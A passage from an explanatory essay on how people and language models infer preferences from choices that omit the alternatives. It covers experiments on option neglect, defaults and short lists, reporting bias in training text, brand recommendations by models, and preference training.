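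In a second experiment, 160 people each compared two choices. In one pair, Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets, while Rachel takes a bag with only X over two other single sweets. Lee passed up more sweets, which could suggest that he likes X more, but he may have wanted A. The model's predictions slightly favoured Rachel as the one who likes X more, and so did the participants' judgements.

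Jern and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues, because Jern and colleagues showed participants different sets of options side by side, one of the conditions that reduced neglect. Annotators usually read one post at a time, and the post may not list the options.

### Constraints and defaults

Understanding that someone had little choice is also different from taking it into account. In *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022) showed 133 children aged 5 to 12 three stories about a child who has to pick a toy. In the last story, the second toy was either on a shelf too high to reach or missing. The researchers then asked whether the child in the story liked the chosen toy more than the other one.

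Some participants first saw two stories in which both toys were available, while others saw only stories without a real choice. The first group had about four times the odds of mentioning the constraint. When one toy was out of reach, that group was also less likely to conclude that the child preferred the toy they took. The difference between the groups was larger among older children.

Nearly all of them had understood the constraint, since they correctly answered 99% of the questions that checked this. An annotator could likewise read that the landlord was selling and still conclude that the writer wanted to leave.

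A default leaves a person free to choose, but their choice may reflect the default rather than their preference. Earlier studies found that people infer a stronger preference from switching away from a default than from accepting it. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested whether this depends on what the default is. They told 120 American adults about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate after their parents had marked one as a good choice.

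Participants rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). Children who took broccoli scored 2.05 on average when their parents had recommended broccoli and 1.43 when their parents had recommended chocolate. Children who took chocolate scored almost the same either way, at 3.87 and 3.84. Obedience is a plausible reason for a child to take broccoli, but it is rarely needed to explain why a child took chocolate.

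For a tenant, the default is often to renew the lease. A tenant who renews on a noisy flat may only be avoiding the nuisance of moving. Renewal is better evidence that the tenant likes the flat if almost anyone would want it, even though this tenant also avoids a move. This reasoning seems sound, but the experiment measured what people infer from defaults and could not test whether those inferences were right.

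### What a short list suggests

Readers can also make too much of the number of options. In *Who Likes It More?*, a chapter of a University of Chicago dissertation, Jang describes two chocolate buyers. Alex likes only Godiva, Hershey's and Lindt, while Casey likes those three and several more. The lists don't show who likes Godiva more, but people tend to pick Alex, whose list is shorter.

In one study, 155 people read about two diners, one choosing between two cuisines and the other choosing among those two and two others. They judged which diner liked one of the shared cuisines more. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the diner with the shorter list, the average was 1.25. In another study, 103 people, most of whom had worked in marketing, sales or customer relations, read lists of drinks that two shoppers might buy. They rated how much each shopper liked a drink that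 appeared on both lists. The average was 7.02 out of 9 for the shopper who listed three drinks and 6.50 for the one who listed six.

The inference can affect whom people give things to and how much they charge. When only one bottle of orange juice was left, 71% of participants gave it to a colleague who had asked for orange juice rather than to one who would have accepted either orange or grapefruit. In another study, participants set prices for buyers and could earn the profit as a bonus. They charged more to buyers with shorter lists, although list length did not affect what a buyer would pay.

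The inference can fail. Suppose one writer would take Mill Street but would rather stay put than take any other flat, and values Mill Street at only £20 a month more than staying. A second writer would take any of five flats, and values Mill Street at £200 a month more than staying. The second writer gains far more from Mill Street despite having the longer list of acceptable flats.

When Jang asked about the whole category, people drew the opposite conclusion and thought the person with the longer list liked the category more. Both judgements can be right, since Casey could like chocolate in general more than Alex does but like Godiva less. The inference about a single option also weakened when participants saw lists from other categories. Jang had predicted this, expecting the extra lists to make people think about how much each person liked the category.

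People ignored the number of options in Hu and colleagues' experiments but relied on it in Jang's, where it measured something different. Hu and colleagues chose the size of the menu at random, so it was unrelated to the diner's tastes, though a longer menu gave the diner a better chance of finding something they loved. In Jang's studies, each person's list contained the options that were good enough for them, so its length could reflect how choosy they were. Jang also showed both lists together, which made the difference in length obvious.

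Jang uses "consideration set" for the options a person would accept, so it excludes any they weighed and found unacceptable. The flats named in a post aren't a consideration set in this sense. The Mill Street post names two, one of which the writer turned down, and it may name so few only because it is short. An annotator who infers from the short list that the writer loves Mill Street would be making the same mistake as Jang's participants, with even less reason.

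Readers may be too confident in general about what other people's words reveal. *An Asymmetry in the Perceived Informativeness of Self vs. Others' Preference Expression* (Luo, Jung and Spiller, 2024) reports four studies with 2,219 participants, who often considered other people's statements of preference more informative than their own. They also thought they would need less information to predict someone else's preferences accurately than to predict their own.

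### Language models as readers

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, gave Jern and colleagues' 47 choices to five language models. One model couldn't rank all 47 at once, so the researchers asked about all 1,081 possible pairs and shuffled the order of the options to keep position from affecting the answers.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Correlation with people's rankings: sweets | Correlation with people's rankings: shocks |
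|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Answer directly | 0.65 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o's direct answers about sweets correlated at 0.77 with how surprising each choice was, but at only 0.59 with what the choice revealed about whether the person likes X. Surprise is a poor guide to whether someone likes X. In the table of sweets, taking X and A over X and B is exactly as surprising as taking X over A, because someone choosing at random would make each choice half the time, but only taking X over A is evidence that the person likes X.

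These results are from spring 2024, and newer models that reason before answering would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o did when it reasoned step by step. But the prompts listed every option and put two choices side by side, a format that also helps people. The results don't show whether a model reading a single post would take into account what else the writer could have chosen.

The same paper tested how well models predict choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. A model that overestimates how well people choose may attribute a puzzling choice to an unusual taste. Given information about the cheaper flat on Park Road, it might infer that the writer disliked the street, when they had never seen the listing.

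Models can also infer a preference from choices that reveal almost nothing. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) described two invented currencies of equal value to two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They told the models that people had preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same way, but when the models chose between payments themselves, they favoured the currency people had taken.

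A reader would make the same mistake with flats by concluding that a writer values quiet highly because the writer took a quiet flat at £900 over a noisy one at £950. Someone who cared only about rent would have made the same choice.

The evidence from the currencies is less clear than it looks, because the prompt also told the models, speaking of the currencies, that people "tend to treat them differently". A cooperative reader might reasonably take that to mean that people like one currency more. The experiment also measured the models' own choices, not their judgements about other people.

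Research has not settled whether newer models allow for the options behind a choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally on tasks about beliefs. Working out what a choice reveals is closer to a belief task, so newer models might do it well. But a model that answers more like a person might also neglect the options, as people do. Again, these experiments tested how the models themselves decide, not how they interpret other people's choices.

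Language models seem good at finding sensible reasons for a choice when they know both options. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares this ability with the usual statistical approach, a logit model with a weight for every measured difference between two options. Nothing in the logit model makes an important difference more likely to explain the choice than a trivial one. In the paper's example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically. A language model asked to explain the choice would mention the small classes.

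Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into a few dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), these dimensions helped a statistical model predict people's later choices. Letting participants correct what the model had inferred about them improved the predictions further.

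The method depends on comparing the right options. If a model is told that the writer chose between Mill Street and the station flat, it will probably suggest quiet as the reason, but if it is told that the choice was between Mill Street and Park Road, it might suggest a larger kitchen. Either reason could sound convincing, so a plausible explanation is no evidence that the analyst has the right set of options. Unlike the participants in these experiments, the writer of an old forum post cannot correct the model.

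### Instructions for annotators and models

The experiments suggest asking about the options before asking about preferences. An annotator or model could answer these questions in order:

- Which options does the text show that the writer could have taken?
- Did a default, a deadline or another person limit the choice?
- Which other options might the writer have considered without naming them?
- What does the choice show about the writer's preferences, given those answers?

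The third question is needed because reminding people how many options there were could backfire when the count comes from a text. An annotator who has just counted two flats in the post may treat the decision as a choice between two, even if the writer viewed six.

Giving readers a "can't tell" option doesn't ensure that they will use it. When Jang's marketing sample compared two shoppers, only 31% chose the midpoint of the scale. Training examples should include free choices as well as constrained ones, since children noticed a constraint more often after seeing free choices.

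The analyst should have the language model reason before it answers, and should shuffle any options listed in the prompt. It also helps to ask about the writer's preferences twice, once assuming that the writer never saw Park Road and once assuming that they turned it down. If both answers are the same, the model is probably ignoring which options the writer had.

Analysts can test readers by changing the options while keeping the choice fixed. They might start with a post that says, "I moved to a quiet flat on Mill Street for £900 a month. There was a noisy one by the station for £750." Each version then adds one sentence:

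| Added sentence | What the choice shows about the value of quiet |
|---|---|
| "Those were the only two I saw, and otherwise they were identical." | at least £150 a month |
| "I also turned down a quiet one for £800." | no clear minimum, because something besides rent and quiet mattered |
| "The noisy one had gone before I could apply." | nothing, because the writer couldn't have taken it |
| "My employer picked the flat for me." | nothing, because the writer didn't choose |
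| "I moved in on a Tuesday." | the same as without the sentence |

Each annotator should see only one version, because comparing versions would draw attention to the options and hide the neglect the test is meant to measure. For the same reason, a model should get each version in a separate conversation.

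## What do language models learn about preferences from text that omits alternatives?

Language models process many posts like the one about Mill Street before anyone asks them to interpret one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This rewards the model for predicting what people write about their choices, whether or not the writing reflects what they wanted, so it could read every post correctly and still get a wrong picture of people's preferences.

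### Three gaps between choices and text

Written accounts differ from actual choices in which decisions people describe, which options they name and which reasons they give. Each difference could carry over into a language model, as illustrated here with invented numbers.

Suppose 10,000 tenants reach the end of their lease, and 8,000 renew while 2,000 move. Renewing is less interesting to write about, so only 1% of those who renew post about it, compared with 20% of those who move. That gives 80 posts about renewing and 400 about moving. A model that predicts these posts well will complete "When my lease ended, I" with moving five times as often as with renewing, although four times as many tenants renewed. Anyone who infers tenants' preferences from those probabilities will conclude that most want to leave.

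In the earlier example of mention rates, a model trained on the accounts that named both Mill Street and the station flat would learn odds of 9 to 1 for Mill Street instead of the true 4.5 to 1. It would therefore overstate how much people will pay for quiet.

Suppose 1,000 people chose to live on Mill Street, half because they wanted quiet and half because they wanted an address that would impress their friends. If 60% of the first group and 6% of the second admit their reason in writing, the model's training text contains 300 mentions of quiet and 30 of status. Some reasons never appear in the text because the writers don't know them themselves, as with the shoppers choosing stockings.

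A model may do better than copy these frequencies, since it also learns from surveys, statistics and complaints about snobbish neighbours. Nobody seems to have traced any of the three gaps from people's actual choices, through training text, to a model's mistaken estimate of what those people want.

| Gap | What researchers have measured | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions people write about | some events appear in text far more or less often than they happen | models overestimate how much people want change |
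| Which options they name | people often leave out ordinary details | models misjudge tastes because rejected options are missing |
| Which reasons they give | people's stated reasons can be wrong | models learn those reasons as people's real motives |

### Murders, breathing and bananas

Before language models, many programs collected general knowledge by counting statements in text, on the assumption that whatever people write often is usually true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, challenged this assumption. They used *reporting bias* to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them, and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text:

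| Frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| plane crashes | 603,933 | motorcycle crashes | 269,158 |

The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Counts of single phrases are crude, and Gordon and Van Durme offered them as a demonstration. A full measurement would require knowing how often each thing really happens.

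They explained the gap partly by Grice's maxim of quantity, which leads writers to omit what readers already know, such as that people breathe, and partly by what people find interesting. Writers mention unsurprising facts that matter to them, such as the homes destroyed in a forest fire, and leave out unusual facts that don't, such as a scratch on someone's arm. So a post about a move may well give the rent, although every flat has one. The bias also varies by genre.

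Selective text can lead a program to absurd conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story that Cyc, a large hand-built database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that period were famous.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) later tested whether language models inherit the bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, they asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. Books mention green bananas more than four times as often as yellow ones, because readers assume that a banana is yellow. Models of the time gave colours for objects that were closer to those in the text than to people's answers.

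In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that much larger models did better on the same objects. Counting phrases in books gave the right typical colour 36% of the time, and the earlier models did about as well. Google's largest PaLM model reached 65% when given five examples. For objects with a single typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82%, compared with 44% for phrase counts. The researchers point out that these models may have learned the colours from longer passages, or learned to give the ordinary colour after a phrase like "most bananas".

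Events are closer to choices than colours are. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared how often people do things with the scores three models gave those actions. The models had picked up some facts that people rarely state, but they overestimated how likely rare events such as dying were. Overall, their scores were further from the real frequencies than raw counts from text were. When the researchers asked what happened as a result of a man getting a parking ticket, one model wrote that he had to pay it, while two versions of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested.

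### What newer tests show

A current language model would almost certainly identify bananas as yellow and breathing as more common than murder. The newest direct test of reporting bias concerns models that handle both images and text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that caption writers tend to leave out where things are, how many there are, what happened before or after, and what is absent. They estimate that only 0.1% of the two billion captions in LAION describe a spatial relation in the picture.

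Training one family of models on more data or making them larger didn't help with spatial relations or time, and helped only slightly with absence. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 97% on spatial relations and time but 65% on absence, where guessing would give 25% and people scored 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42% on absence. These models date from 2024, and their makers haven't published the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of why they failed or how models in late 2026 would do. The weakness with absence is still relevant because an unchosen option is something that didn't happen.

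Asking for the missing information worked better than scale. When people captioned 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, two captions described something absent, compared with 52 when the instructions requested such details. Asking for counts and positions didn't lead people to write about time as well. This suggests that researchers who want training text to include rejected options should ask writers for them specifically, since longer accounts may not contain them.

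### Are omitted options harder to recover than omitted colours?

Ripe bananas look much alike, so a model can learn something about all of them from one sentence about a yellow banana. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that in pictures, black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Consideration sets vary even more. Whether this writer saw the Park Road listing that week is a fact about one person, and if they didn't record it, probably nobody else did.

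Mistakes about options are also harder to correct. A model that gives too much probability to green bananas will predict some sentences badly, and training will push it towards yellow. But as the earlier examples showed, people who like paying rent and people who overlook cheap flats can make the same choices. If they also write the same posts, both explanations predict the text equally well, and training on those posts won't favour the true one.

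A counterargument is that other texts supply what a single post leaves out. A model may have learned from the week's listings, from tenants who asked a forum about three flats before choosing, and from people who wrote "I wish I'd known about Park Road." Gordon and Van Durme also find clues in how people express surprise. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "I meant to renew, but the landlord sold up" implies that renewing was the ordinary plan, even though few people write about renewing.

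This seems a strong argument about people in general. Estimating average tastes in the earlier examples required only the share of people who noticed Park Road, and a model might learn roughly how often renters overlook such listings. The argument is much weaker for an individual writer, because knowing that half of renters miss a listing doesn't reveal whether this writer missed it. It also shows only that the training text contains the information, not that a model will use it when someone asks what people want.

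### The options that models offer

People now ask models for advice before choosing, so the options a model names can become part of their consideration set. Several studies from 2026 measured which brands appear in models' answers.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They repeated each request 40 times without web search, which produced 1,200 lists. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled all five places in every list of cordless drills. Craftsman, a well-known American brand, never appeared, and neither did L.L.Bean in the lists of hiking jackets.

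The researchers then changed the request to see whether the models knew these two brands at all:

| What the request contained | Lists that included Craftsman | Lists that included L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| only the type of product | 0% | 0% |
| a buyer's needs and circumstances | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| language from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models had evidently learned something about both brands but named them only when given the right cue, much like the people in Nedungadi's experiments. A brand's absence from a model's list is therefore poor evidence that the model rates it badly. The zeros are also less dramatic than they look, because the lists were limited to five and a brand that always came sixth would score zero too.

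Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, used 2,070 more varied questions, written for people with different priorities, such as saving money or protecting the environment. Averaged over ten topics, each of three models included its favourite among its first five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also leaned heavily towards American options. Gemini's ten most recommended cities for a weekend away were all in the United States. The questions were in English and didn't give the user's location, so some of this preference may reflect a reasonable guess about who was asking.

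The lists are also stable over time. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 questions about five industries to three systems in February and September, five times each. The 50 brands studied kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. However, Żatuchin requested the same model versions both times, so the result shows little about whether a new model would give the same lists. Perplexity, which searches the web, changed the brands it named more than the two systems that answered from memory did. In September, the three systems agreed on the most-named brand for 61% of questions.

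### How much does frequency in text explain?

A simple theory is that models recommend whatever their training text mentions most. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could test part of it because the OLMo models' training data is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and asked two OLMo models which item in each pair was more popular.

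For products, the larger model's ranking correlated with the counts at 0.72, and the smaller model's at 0.65. But the researchers had chosen the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned products from a larger sample, so a model could do well just by telling famous products from obscure ones. Among the 200 most-mentioned products, the larger model's correlation was only 0.43. The counts explain much less when the choice is between famous brands, as it usually is in recommendations.

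Judging a brand popular is also different from recommending it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, separately, to recommend some and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand models picked most often was different from the one they named most often. For example, they named Nike but picked Brooks, and named Google but picked DuckDuckGo. The brand a model named appeared in its recommendations 83% of the time, but the model picked it only 31% of the time.

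Language models still strongly favor a familiar brand over names they have never seen. In an experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. That may be sensible, since a shopper might distrust brands nobody has heard of.

How often a brand appears in text probably helps determine whether a model can name it, while something else affects whether the model recommends it. Malthouse and colleagues found that Google searches for a brand predicted its prominence in the lists better than advertising or news coverage did. That is only a correlation, and neither they nor Żatuchin counted how often brands appear in the models' training text.

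### From answers back into text

If people buy what models recommend and then write about it, the recommendations could change the text that later models learn from. Rienecker and colleagues warn of this, and *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) describes a similar loop in which popular items get recommended more and more. Neither study followed the loop through successive models.

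*LLM Biases* (2026) explains how a model could exaggerate a small lead. It analyzes recommendation systems built like language models, where items that are common in the training data gain an early advantage in how the system represents them. The system then turns scores into probabilities with an exponential formula like the logit model's, so a lead of two units multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4.

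Suppose 60% of drill reviews are about brand A and the rest are about brand B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a model trained on them recommends A at the square of those odds, or 2.25 to 1. If everyone buys and reviews what the model recommends, and the next model learns only from the new reviews, it will recommend A at about 5 to 1, and the one after that at about 26 to 1. But if 70% of reviewers ignore models and keep choosing A 60% of the time, A's share of reviews settles at about 65%. This feedback could therefore have a large or small effect, depending on how many people keep finding options for themselves.

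The loop matters for reconstruction because it removes evidence of rejections as well as purchases. A shopper who never hears of brand B won't write that they turned it down. Later readers, human or machine, will find fewer comparisons that include B and may infer that people don't like it. But the loop would not necessarily favour the market leader, since Parikh found models picking smaller brands over famous ones.

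Text written by models can also pass on omissions. Kamath and colleagues found that descriptions in a dataset written partly by GPT-4 rarely mentioned absence or time, much like captions written by people.

### Training on recorded comparisons

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers and then on preferences. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, each example contains a request and two answers, one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. The method assumes the logit model, with an answer's quality as its utility and only these two answers in the denominator. The record contains both options, so nobody has to guess what belongs in the denominator, as the analyst of a forum post must. The developer also decides which answers to leave out, so the omissions don't depend on which answer the judge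 prefers, whereas some writers mention a rejected flat only when it makes their choice look sensible.

Parikh traced brand recommendations through this process in three open models with a released version from each stage. Parikh gave each version a list containing the brand most models name, the brand most models pick, and a third brand. Pretraining had already linked the picked brands with advice. After training on good answers, the models assigned the picked brand a 52% to 58% probability against the named one. Preference training raised that by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3 8B. The evidence is weakest for OLMo 3 7B, whose generated answers didn't shift until a later stage.

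The preference data contained almost no comparisons of brands. A search of 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3 found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that recommended the picked brand. The models must have generalised from judgements about other things. The effect also went beyond brands. OLMo 3 7B's probability of choosing pesto when asked for a sauce rose from 5% after pretraining to 67% after preference training.

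The preferences also weren't necessarily human. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu 3 about 8 points (uncertainty range 2 to 14) towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. For half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers simply marked a larger model's answer as better than a much smaller model's.

Recorded pairs therefore solve the missing-options problem only for the choice between two answers. A judge might prefer an answer recommending Mill Street to one recommending the station flat because the first is better written, without caring about either flat. And if neither answer mentions Park Road, the record of the judge's comparison is complete but contains no evidence about whether anyone would rather live there.
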